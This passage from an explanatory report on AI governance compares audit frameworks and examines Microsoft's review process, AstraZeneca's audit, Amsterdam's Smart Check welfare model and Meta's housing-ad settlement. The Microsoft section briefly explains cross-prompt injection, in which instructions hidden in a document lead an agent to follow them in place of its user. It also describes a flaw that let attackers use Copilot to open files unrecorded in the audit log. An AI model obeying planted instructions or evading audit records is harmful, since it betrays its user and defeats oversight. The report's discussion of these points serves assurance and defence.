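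An outside certification body can then audit the management system and issue a certificate. Its auditors may check the records of particular products to see whether staff follow the procedures, but the standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio. The vendor of the screening tool could know that the tool misses 25% of children at risk and still hold a certificate, if it had assessed that risk properly, the right manager had accepted it and the records were in order. The certificate gives the agency some confidence that the vendor has a working procedure for such risks, but it does not show that the tool is safe enough to use on families.

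A certificate's scope may also cover only some of a company's products or offices. The agency should therefore ask the vendor for the scope, for its reasons for leaving out any of the standard's suggested controls, and for test results on the version the agency plans to buy.

### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, publishes the three lines model, which companies used for financial and other risks long before AI. At the agency, the roles might look like this:

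- First line: the data team and casework managers, who build and run the tool and deal with its risks day to day
- Second line: risk and compliance staff, who set the rules, give advice and challenge the first line's decisions
- Third line: internal auditors, who examine the work of both and report to the agency's board

The data team knows the tool best but wants to finish it. Risk staff are less attached to it, but after months of advising the data team, they share responsibility for the result. Internal auditors can judge both groups more freely, provided they did not help build or approve the tool. The internal audit department proposed for frontier AI companies would have this third role.

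Three departments can still repeat one mistake if they all rely on the same evidence. If the data team tests the tool on the wrong families, the risk staff may approve the results and the auditors may confirm that the approval followed the rules. The auditors can reduce this risk by rerunning some tests on records they choose themselves.

The three frames fit together, because each covers something different.

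| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | Three lines model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it provides | Outcomes to aim for | Requirements for a management system | A division of roles |
| Where audits sit | Mostly in measure | Compulsory internal audits, plus an outside audit for the certificate | The third line |
| Can an organisation get a certificate? | No | Yes, for the management system | No |

### One product at Microsoft

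Microsoft uses NIST's four functions and adds a review before release. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes how several products went through this process. One of them is Copilot Cowork, an AI agent within Microsoft 365 Copilot that carries out office tasks such as sending emails and arranging meetings.

The rules come from the company's Responsible AI Standard, which more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite in the past year. Some of its requirements apply to every AI product and others only to particular cases, such as agents. A product also needs a Sensitive Use review if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Cowork needed this review because it can act on a user's behalf.

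The reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team to map the risks. They were concerned about harmful content, inaccurate or unreliable work, jailbreaks and cross-prompt injections. In a cross-prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. The agent may then follow those instructions instead of its user's.

The product team then measured these risks with custom tests. Microsoft reports that Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" while maintaining its performance. It does not say what the resistance was higher than, and it gives no failure rates, so a customer cannot tell whether one hidden instruction in ten succeeds or one in ten thousand.

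The mitigations are easier to judge. Cowork can use only the data and functions that its user can already access. It warns the user about suspected prompt injections, refuses to evaluate the performance of individual employees and tells recipients that AI helped to produce its output. It also asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. That exception could matter a great deal, because a manager who tells Cowork to answer everyone still waiting for a reply may have authorised 30 emails that nobody will read before they go out.

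Microsoft released Cowork in stages, first through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and then to customers generally in June, along with a document on its intended uses and limitations. Between the two releases, the company collected feedback and checked that the safeguards worked in practice.

Once a product is in use, Microsoft relies heavily on logs, and a fault in Copilot showed that the logs also need checking. Outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without this being recorded in the Unified Audit Log, a central record of what users and administrators do. An auditor who trusted that log would have concluded that nobody had opened the files. Microsoft had recorded the activity in a separate logging system. It analysed more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence of harm to customers and repaired the audit log.

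The same process led to different work on Copilot Health, which uses people's medical records and data from wearable devices to answer their health questions. The reviewers worried that it might rely on poor sources, or answer before the user had mentioned something important. A person who asks about calf pain, for instance, may not think to mention a recent long flight. More than 250 clinicians and members of the public evaluated it, and the developers designed it to ask follow-up questions. Microsoft opened it to selected adults in the United States in May 2026.

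While testing the image generator MAI-Image-1, the team noticed that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children the user had not asked for. It therefore made the safety filter more sensitive, accepting that the filter would also block some harmless images.

### What Microsoft's counts leave out

Microsoft also publishes figures for the programme as a whole. They cover two different periods.

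| Activity | Period | Count |
|---|---|---:|
| Sensitive Use reviews | July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 |
| Reviews of generative AI products and features | July 2025 to June 2026 | Nearly 2,500 |
| AI Red Team operations | 2025 | More than 100 |
| Topics with an incident response playbook | 2025 | 13 |
| Submissions to the security response centre | 2025 | More than 11,000 |

Most of these figures measure effort. The chapters on how Microsoft develops and uses AI do not report how many releases the reviewers stopped, delayed or changed. The reviews would seem to matter a great deal if the reviewers required changes in 300 of the 450 sensitive cases, but if they required changes in only five, either the product teams prepare unusually well or the reviewers rarely object.

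It is unclear how thorough a typical review was. Microsoft describes the 2,500 cases in one place as pre-release reviews and in another as cases that teams submitted for expert guidance. Each case would count once in the total, whether it involved an hour of advice or a month of testing.

The incident figures are more informative because they include some results. More than 600 of the 11,000 submissions became full AI safety or security cases. Staff classified 28% of these cases as not a vulnerability and 13%, roughly 80, as harm derived from AI. A similar breakdown of the release reviews would show how often they make a difference.

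In the three lines model, Microsoft's product teams are the first line, and the Office of Responsible AI, which runs the Sensitive Use reviews, is part of the second. Microsoft describes the work of both at length but gives no findings from third-line audits. Such audits must exist for some products, since Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) states that the company holds ISO 42001 certification for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Foundry and GitHub Copilot.

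### AstraZeneca's audit

Microsoft sells AI, so its programme mainly examines products before customers receive them. A drug company instead has to oversee AI systems scattered among research, manufacturing, sales and other departments, and it may have bought many of those systems from outside. Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi observed one such company, the multinational AstraZeneca, for 12 months while it prepared for and underwent an audit against its own ethics principles (*Operationalising AI Governance through Ethics-Based Auditing*, 2022).

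The company's main difficulties had little to do with algorithms or fairness measures. Mökander and Floridi list four, all familiar from other attempts to govern large organisations:

- applying the same standards across departments that were used to making their own decisions
- deciding what the audit should cover
- communicating the new rules and getting staff to change how they worked
- measuring whether any of it made a difference

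Deciding which systems to audit is difficult. A definition of "AI" that includes every statistical model may require a drug company to audit calculations that its scientists have used safely for decades, while a definition limited to recent machine learning may leave out an old scoring formula that affects patients.

The study shows that a large company can carry out an ethics-based audit, but it does not show that the audit made the company's systems safer or fairer. A companion article from the same year, which Mökander and Floridi wrote with AstraZeneca employees, recommends building on existing policies, concentrating on risks in development and purchasing, and training staff continuously. This is sensible advice from people with first-hand experience. But some of them had helped to run the programme they were describing, and their article too lists measuring the programme's effects as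 an unsolved problem.

### How common such programmes are

Microsoft and AstraZeneca are unusually large companies that chose to describe their work. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, gives a broader picture, covering 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers used a language model to search annual reports, policies and other public documents for answers to a standard set of questions. The model could record only answers that the documents stated explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

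| What the company reports | Share of all 2,972 companies |
|---|---:|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Alignment with a formal AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |

Companies are much more likely to report a strategy than the tools to carry it out. A company without a register of its models, for example, would struggle to tell an auditor what to audit. Of the 13% of companies that name a framework, 53% cite the EU's AI Act, 12% (about 46 companies) cite the NIST framework and 10% (about 39) cite ISO/IEC standards on AI. Few companies, then, publicly cite the two frameworks that specialists discuss most.

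On one page, the study gives the share of companies aligned with a framework as 28.7% instead of 13%. The lower figure must be correct, because the same page also reports that nearly nine in ten companies do not commit to any framework.

The study found that 836 of 2,972 companies, or 28%, report some kind of impact assessment for AI. It also gives figures of 11% for environmental assessments and 7% for human rights assessments, but the base for these percentages is unclear. The page of key statistics apparently treats them as shares of the 836, while the detailed findings treat them as shares of all 2,972. The 7% would be about 59 companies in the first case and about 208 in the second.

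The larger number is almost certainly correct. The study lists five types of assessment, and the shares for data protection (18%), privacy (14%), environment (11%), human rights (7%) and ethics (5%) add up to 55%. If these were shares of the 836 companies, each of which reports at least one assessment, the total would be at least 100%, unless almost half of them used only some other type. If they are shares of the whole sample, a company with any assessment reports about two types on average, which is plausible.

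Companies that assess impacts are also more likely to plan for human oversight. Of the 836 that report assessing impacts, 28.7% also report an oversight policy, compared with about 6% of the rest. Even so, most of the 836 do not explain who would intervene if they found a possible harm.

Third-party audits are even rarer. Only 9% of companies report controls to reduce bias, and only 2% of those mention a third-party audit among them, or about five companies out of nearly 3,000.

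All these figures measure what companies publish. A bank may test its lending model every week and never mention it, perhaps because it sees no benefit in telling competitors or lawyers. Thomson Reuters states in its summary that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", but the study shows only that they do not report any. The figures can also overstate what companies do, since a company can publish an oversight policy that nobody follows.

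World Benchmarking Alliance researchers found a similar gap between principles and practice in the public disclosures of 200 technology companies. Of these, 77 had published AI principles, but only 24 explained how they govern AI internally. Inexperience is a weaker excuse for these companies than for most, because they work more closely with AI.

### Why executives give a rosier picture

Companies look far better prepared in a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY. According to EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, companies had adopted an average of seven of ten responsible AI measures. In technology, media and telecommunications, 72% of companies said they conduct independent assessments of their AI governance and controls, compared with 61% in other industries.

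The two studies required different evidence. EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives anonymously online in July and August 2025, so an executive's "yes" was enough. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO counted a practice only if there was a statement about it in a public document or from the company. If the bank's technology chief took part in EY's survey, the weekly tests would count there but not in the study of disclosures.

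The samples also differ. EY surveyed only companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and every respondent had some responsibility for AI. The disclosure study also favoured large companies, but it included some with a market value below $2 billion. In that study, 16.4% of the largest companies reported independent AI ethics resources, compared with 6% of the smallest. This ten-point gap is too small to explain why EY found independent assessments at most companies while the disclosure study found hardly any third-party audits. EY's phrase is also much broader, since a company could count a review by its own internal auditors as independent.

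EY's respondents were in effect assessing their own work, and may not have been well placed to do so. When EY asked them to match the right controls to five AI risks, only 12% got all five right. The figure was 11% among chief risk officers and 6% among chief executives. An executive who cannot tell which control deals with which risk may sincerely believe that the company has the controls it needs when it does not.

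The results also depend on how the questions were worded. In an earlier survey of 975 executives, conducted in March and April of the same year, EY (2025) found that only a third of companies had responsible controls for their current AI models. So many companies are unlikely to have improved so much in four months. The later survey counted steps such as publishing principles and setting up a committee, which are easier to complete than effective controls. EY also sells AI governance advice and assessments of AI systems, so it benefits when executives see these measures as normal and profitable.

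The share of large companies with some kind of programme probably lies between the two sets of figures. The lower set is more relevant to customers and job applicants, because they cannot rely on a safeguard they have no way to check.

### Deciding what gets a close look

No organisation can examine every AI system as closely as Microsoft examined Copilot Health. NIST therefore expects organisations to match the amount of risk management to their risk tolerance. Canada's government does this with a points score. At Microsoft, an employee answers a short set of factual questions, and the company's software uses the answers to select the requirements the product must meet.

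The result also determines who does the testing. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, manually tests products the company designates as high-risk. Teams that build other products generally do their own red teaming, and reviewers look at the results before launch. Those products therefore lack the separation between builders and testers that NIST recommends.

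This is a reasonable use of scarce experts if the sorting is accurate. Product teams have an incentive to choose answers that lead to less work, and even an honest team may not realise how customers will use its product. A product rated too low then goes unreviewed, as Canada's Level I systems do.

An organisation can check whether it has sorted its products correctly by risk by giving some of those rated low-risk a full review. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI products, 100 of which are high-risk, and its questionnaire wrongly rates ten of those as low-risk. If reviewers pick 100 products at random from the 910 rated low-risk, they have about a 69% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If they find one, they should work out which question led to the wrong rating, then recheck every product with the same answer to that question.

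Organisations should also reassess a system's risk rating whenever there is a change in what it can do, which data it can reach or who uses it. For example, Cowork with permission to send emails poses different risks from Cowork with permission only to draft them, even if the underlying model is the same.

### Who can stop a release

A review has little force if nobody involved can stop the product. Microsoft describes several ways to stop a project. Its rules for deploying other companies' AI applications prohibit uses in its restricted categories. The team behind a customer-service agent on Microsoft's website runs automated tests and halts deployment if the results fall below a set standard. For its most capable models, the company has promised to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

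Bans and test thresholds are fairly easy to apply. The promise to pause is harder, because somebody has to judge whether a mitigation is sufficient while colleagues are waiting to launch. Microsoft's senior leaders oversee the programme through a Responsible AI Council, and a committee of the board receives regular reports. But the company does not explain who decides when reviewers object to a release and the product team disagrees. The council meets quarterly, so it cannot settle many such disputes before a launch.

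The power to hold a release fits better in the second line, with staff who know the product but do not depend on its sales. Internal auditors should not have this power, because an auditor who approves a release in March cannot give an impartial opinion in September on whether the company should have approved it. If the product team wants to appeal, it should go to a senior executive outside the product's chain of command, who must put the reasons for any approval in writing. Internal auditors can later compare those reasons with what happened.

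The organisation also has to decide what happens if the reviewers have not finished by the launch date. Suppose the child welfare agency's vendor plans to install a new version of the screening tool on Monday, and on Friday the agency's risk officer is still waiting for test results. If the update goes ahead unless somebody objects, the vendor can avoid scrutiny by sending the results late. If the update needs the officer's signature, the old version stays in use until the officer has read the results.

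## Does a combination of methods protect people better than an audit alone?

A risk officer who has to sign off on an update may have favourable reports from an auditor, a red team and the staff who wrote the impact assessment. How much more assurance these reports give than the audit alone depends on whether all three teams could have missed the same fault.

### How missed faults add up

Suppose the audit misses 30% of a system's faults, the red team 40% and the impact assessment 50%. If they fail independently, so that a fault one team misses is no harder for the others to find, the share that all three miss is:

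0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06

Out of 1,000 faults, 60 get through, compared with 300 after the audit alone.

Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 faults appear only when real people use the system, so no team can find them beforehand. If each team still misses the same number overall, it must be missing fewer of the other 900.

| Method | Missed out of all 1,000 | Missed out of the 900 visible faults |
|---|---:|---:|
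| Audit | 300 | 200 (22%) |
| Red team | 400 | 300 (33%) |
| Impact assessment | 500 | 400 (44%) |

Multiplying the last three percentages gives 3.3%, so the three methods together miss about 30 of the visible faults. They also miss the 100 invisible ones, which brings the total to 130, or 13% of all faults. This is more than twice the first estimate. In the worst case, the red team and the assessors find nothing that the auditor missed, and the total stays at 300.

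Methods should therefore differ in what they look at. Suppose the agency adds one more check. A second impact assessment by another team, again missing 44% of the visible faults, would find 500 faults on its own, but added to the existing checks it would cut the total missed only from 130 to 113. A small pilot that found just half of the invisible faults and none of the visible ones would cut the total to 80.

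These rates are invented, and an organisation can rarely measure its own, because nobody counts the faults that every method misses. The calculation also leaves out repairs. If the agency repairs only half of the faults that the three methods find, it removes 435. An agency that relies on the audit alone but has to repair every fault the audit finds removes 700.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried nearly all of these methods on Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to flag welfare applications that might contain serious errors. Most of the public evidence comes from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, and from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology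 Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

The city had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker read each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to do the initial screening instead, so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find errors more often. It hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

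The designers chose an explainable boosting machine. This type of model mostly adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic of an application, so staff can see what raised a score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

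The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled over half of those cases as worth investigating, but in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted the labels were open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of some groups, the model could learn to flag those groups too often.

The city then chose to measure fairness by the false positive share, the proportion of a whole group that is wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. Figures from Lighthouse Reports for the first version of the model show that this choice mattered.

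| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the measures. But flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, so a city that had chosen the false discovery rate as its measure would have tried to help Dutch applicants instead. The measures conflict because the groups have different base rates, as with the child abuse screening tool. The table implies that staff considered about 60% of the non-Dutch cases worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones.

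Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved the project. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register of government algorithms, also lists assessments of the effects on privacy and human rights, and training to keep staff from trusting the model too much.

The Participation Council did not approve the plan. It had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff first presented the plan to them in autumn 2021, and they remained unpersuaded after two further meetings. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research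 platform, the council also objected to the use of variables such as year of birth and to the lack of democratic control. The designers removed age and some other variables, and the city went ahead despite the council's objections.

### From the first test to the pilot

In May 2022 the city tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Experts checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a model. The table shows which groups of applicants the model and the caseworkers each wrongly flagged more often.

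| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals | Women |
| First model | Non-Western nationals, nearly twice as often as Western nationals | Men, 14% more often than women |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch nationals | Women, 22% more often than men |

The team knew the city would cancel the project unless they corrected the bias in the first model. They reweighted the training data by nationality, which nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

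The repair made some disparities worse, which the city's chosen measure did not show. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates grew. It also found that full-time parents, whom the first model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse. The city had not checked its results for parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could also hide bias against migrant women.

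In the 2023 pilot, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and applicants could now face an investigation because of their score. The number of investigations rose instead of falling. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigators were hardly more likely to find errors in the cases the model flagged than in those caseworkers chose. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. Some of the team had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

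### Did the programme fail?

Smart Check could be called a failure because years of careful work did not produce a fair system. De Zwart told the journalists that the city had done everything the "responsible-AI world" recommends and still continued with a fundamentally bad idea. The Participation Council told the city to stop 20 months before it did. If the city had listened, it would have saved money and spared the people it investigated needlessly during the pilot.

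The other reading is that the programme worked. The pilot exposed the bias when the model had processed only 1,600 applications, and an official with the power to stop the project did so. Few of the organisations discussed so far have tested their own fix in real use, accepted a bad result and withdrawn the system.

The second reading better answers the narrower question of whether several methods protect people better than one audit. An auditor who examined the reweighted model in early 2023, using the city's own measure, would have found almost no difference between Western and non-Western applicants. If the city had relied on that finding alone, it might have used the model on every applicant for years. Only the pilot used a different kind of evidence, and the data protection officer, the commission and Deloitte could not have seen its results either, because they all gave their approval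 before it.

The Participation Council also considered whether the city should score welfare applicants at all. The city treated the council's objections mainly as advice on which variables to remove.

Stopping the model did not make the process fair. Applications went back to the caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias in human decisions but, as of June 2025, had postponed it several times.

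### What the data explain

The rise in investigations has a likely cause. Because over half of the training cases were worth investigating, the model learned to expect many more errors than real applications contain. Suppose exactly half of the training cases were worth investigating and 7% of real applications are. If the data are otherwise alike, the real odds for an application that scores 0.56 are:

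(0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.096

That is a probability of about 9%, not 56%. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low, and says the city could easily have raised it. Investigators would then have bothered fewer people but missed more errors.

The threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction. The team had reweighted the data only by nationality, yet the bias between men and women reversed too. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers had, and nobody has shown why. Perhaps the people who applied in 2023 differed from those in the earlier data, or the reweighting had side effects in real use.

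Chance may also have contributed to the 22% difference between women and men. Lighthouse Reports' article gives no margin of error for it, and how easily chance could produce such a difference depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the figures were 20% and 24.4%, it would arise about one time in thirty.

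This uncertainty may help explain why accounts of the pilot conflict. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. But Groot Wassink later told the city council that a pilot whose algorithm "contained enormous bias" would have been hard to justify. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. The city had good reason to stop under any of these accounts, because it had made the absence of discrimination a condition for continuing.

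It is also unclear how the model compared with caseworkers during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register entry may reconcile these accounts, since it describes staff checking the model's flags before a full investigation. Such a check can remove a mistaken flag, but it does not show whom a caseworker would have flagged without the model.

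The journalists' analysis also has limits. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals for eight groupings, such as sex, age and citizenship. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers but could not check them independently. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain. Separate totals for women and for migrants also do not show how the model treated migrant women, the gap that de Zwart had warned about.

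The public register entry for Smart Check is less complete than the journalists' account. The entry, last changed in September 2025, correctly lists the system as out of use. But it still describes the model as fairer and more effective than staff, as the city believed before the pilot. It leaves out the pilot's results, so a city looking there for a model to copy would not learn how the pilot turned out.

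### Meta's housing advertisements

Amsterdam's officials could decide for themselves whether to continue. Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave up some of that freedom in 2022, when it settled a case over housing advertisements shown to US users. Journalists, civil-rights auditors and academics had found bias in how Meta delivered advertisements. The US housing department investigated, and the Justice Department sued under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing.

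According to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta had to give up its audience-selection tool for housing advertisements and also build a system to reduce disparities in who saw them. Meta paid a fine of $115,054, the legal maximum but trivial for such a company. The court judgment mattered more than the fine, as it placed Meta under oversight for four years. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports that this oversight ran until June 27, 2026, and that the court had the final say in disputes over the information Meta had to provide.

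The terms of a settlement matter. In a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, Meta agreed to change some of its advertising tools, but outside auditors later found that demographic bias persisted. In 2022 the Justice Department instead required Meta to achieve a result that a reviewer could measure.

Meta calls its repair the Variance Reduction System. Advertisements on Facebook compete in an automatic auction each time a user could see one. For a housing advertisement, the system compares the people who have seen it so far with the people it could have reached, then raises or lowers the bid for the next user. The size of the disparity is the variance:

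variance = ½ × the sum of the gaps between each group's expected and actual share of views

A group's expected share is its share of all advertisement views by eligible users over the previous 30 days. If women's expected share is 52% but they account for 60% of an advertisement's views, the gap is eight points for both women and men, so the variance is 8%. Meta uses the gender people report but has to estimate race from surnames and postcodes.

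The parties agreed on the numerical targets in January 2023, and the targets became stricter in stages. They set the share of housing advertisements that must stay within a variance of 10% and the share that must stay within 5%. The table covers advertisements with more than 1,000 views. Its figures come from the first (2023) and fifth (2024) *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reports by Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed Meta's compliance.

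| Variance | Target, January to April 2023 | Result | Target, May to August 2024 | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods. Guidehouse also verified compliance in its second, third and fourth reports. The improvement between the two periods is evidence that a company can keep a repair working for more than a year when somebody keeps measuring it.

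Guidehouse's independence had limits. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, though the Justice Department had to consent. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied, so it could catch an error in the arithmetic more easily than an error in the underlying records. It also tested Meta's calculations on invented data. The random noise that Meta adds to protect privacy made its results look worse, at least in the test in Guidehouse's first report, where it reduced the share of invented advertisements within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%.

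### What the targets missed

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), who had no contract with Meta, tested the repair in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They bought pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one of each pair as housing, which switches the system on. None of the six advertisements they used was actually for housing, because leaving the label off a real housing advertisement would have broken Meta's rules. They made 36 comparisons, half for race and half for sex.

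Without the system, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The researchers had no access to Meta's expected shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the advertisements run with the system on. This may make the system look somewhat more accurate than it is. Still, the system brought the audiences of advertisements for golf and for a hair product aimed at Black women close to the same average, which is good evidence of an effect because these audiences would normally be very different.

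The repair also reduced an advertisement's reach by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. An advertiser who could previously reach 1,000 people would now reach about 900 on the same budget. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement. This is called levelling down, in which a company reduces a gap without helping anyone. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) also points out that Meta can meet the targets this way.

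Imana and colleagues identify two further gaps in the targets, one of which is that they count views rather than people. If 100 men each see an advertisement for a home once and one woman sees it 100 times, the views are split evenly between men and women, even though only one woman has learned about the home.

The other gap is that every advertisement counts equally, whether 1,000 or a million people see it. The final target for race lets 19% of advertisements exceed a variance of 10%. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the most-viewed 19% accounted for 79% of all views. Meta could therefore meet the target while leaving most views uncorrected, though the researchers do not show that it has done so.

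Imana and colleagues tested an alternative to Meta's system. It splits an advertisement's budget, and it reached more people in every group at a lower cost. The settlement gave Meta a strong reason to reduce variance but no reason to choose the method that was best for people looking for a home. Guidehouse received no information on costs, so its reports could not reveal the problem. Outside researchers found it by measuring something Guidehouse did not.

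### Comparing whole programmes

Amsterdam and Meta are single cases, and controlled comparisons of whole programmes are scarce. A good study would have some organisations rely on audits and similar ones run a full programme, and measure the harm to people in each group. Neither case provides this comparison, and neither does the second Gender Shades test, which compared audited companies with unaudited ones.

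A smaller experiment by Imana and colleagues is the closest these two cases come to a controlled comparison. The law requires Meta to meet the targets only for housing advertisements, but Meta voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit. The researchers ran the same hair-product advertisement under different labels, with three audiences.

| Label | Black users' share of the audience |
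|---|---:|
| None | 60–65% |
| Jobs or credit (voluntary) | 55–60% |
| Housing (under the settlement) | 43–44% |

Black users were expected to make up about 42% of the audience. The housing label brought their share close to that figure, while the voluntary labels made much less difference and left the variance above 10%. The company and the advertisement were the same, so the legal duty is a plausible explanation for the difference. But the researchers used only one advertisement, and Meta has not published its targets for jobs and credit, so it may have chosen a looser limit for some other reason. The experiment also compares a binding repair with a voluntary one, which is only part of the difference between a full programme and an audit.

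The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) compared nine systems against one set of criteria. It found that the police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias, and that the national identity office could not independently verify how its algorithm judged passport photographs. These are serious weaknesses in control, but the court did not count how many people the nine systems harmed, and a well-documented system could still treat people worse than a poorly documented one.

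Amsterdam's own audit office examined the city's framework for managing algorithms. In its official reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the city welcomed the finding that the framework adequately addressed 49 of 61 relevant risks. The city sent the reply on October 10, about six weeks before it stopped Smart Check. The office had also recommended a feasibility test for algorithms and said that the city's executive should itself decide whether they are fair. Both would have been useful for Smart Check, but the score of 49 out of 61 did not measure how likely an applicant was to be investigated by mistake.

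Better comparisons are hard to make, partly because organisations choose their own programmes. A careful company may run more checks and also build safer products, so its good record does not prove that the checks work.

Comparing the two approaches would also require many systems. Suppose 10% of systems seriously harm people after an audit alone, and a full programme halves that to 5%. Researchers would need about 430 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few organisations have that many comparable systems, and fewer would let researchers choose at random which ones get only an audit.

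A single organisation can run a smaller experiment. Amsterdam could have randomly assigned half of the 1,600 applications to caseworkers and half to the model. Investigators could then have checked the flagged cases and a random sample of the rest, without knowing whether a caseworker or the model had flagged a case. The sample might still have been too small to compare women with men, but the city would have learned whether investigations rose because of the model or because the applications had changed.

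## What do laws require besides audits?

The court judgment that made Meta fix its housing advertisements bound only that company. Legislators can place similar duties on a whole industry. Several recent laws require companies to assess risks, reduce them and report what goes wrong. Some also require an independent audit, though companies rarely have to change their products after a bad result.

### The yearly cycle under the Digital Services Act

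The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its strictest rules for platforms and search engines whose monthly users make up at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people. These include Facebook, TikTok, Booking.com and Wikipedia. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission, the EU's executive, added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026, classing ChatGPT as a search engine.

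Each year, the company behind such a service has to:

1. Assess the service's "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, elections and fundamental rights. The assessment must cover the part played by recommender systems, content moderation and advertising.
2. Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.
3. Hire an independent auditor to check whether it meets its obligations under the DSA, including the first two steps.
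4. Answer the auditor's recommendations in a published report. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes what it will do instead.

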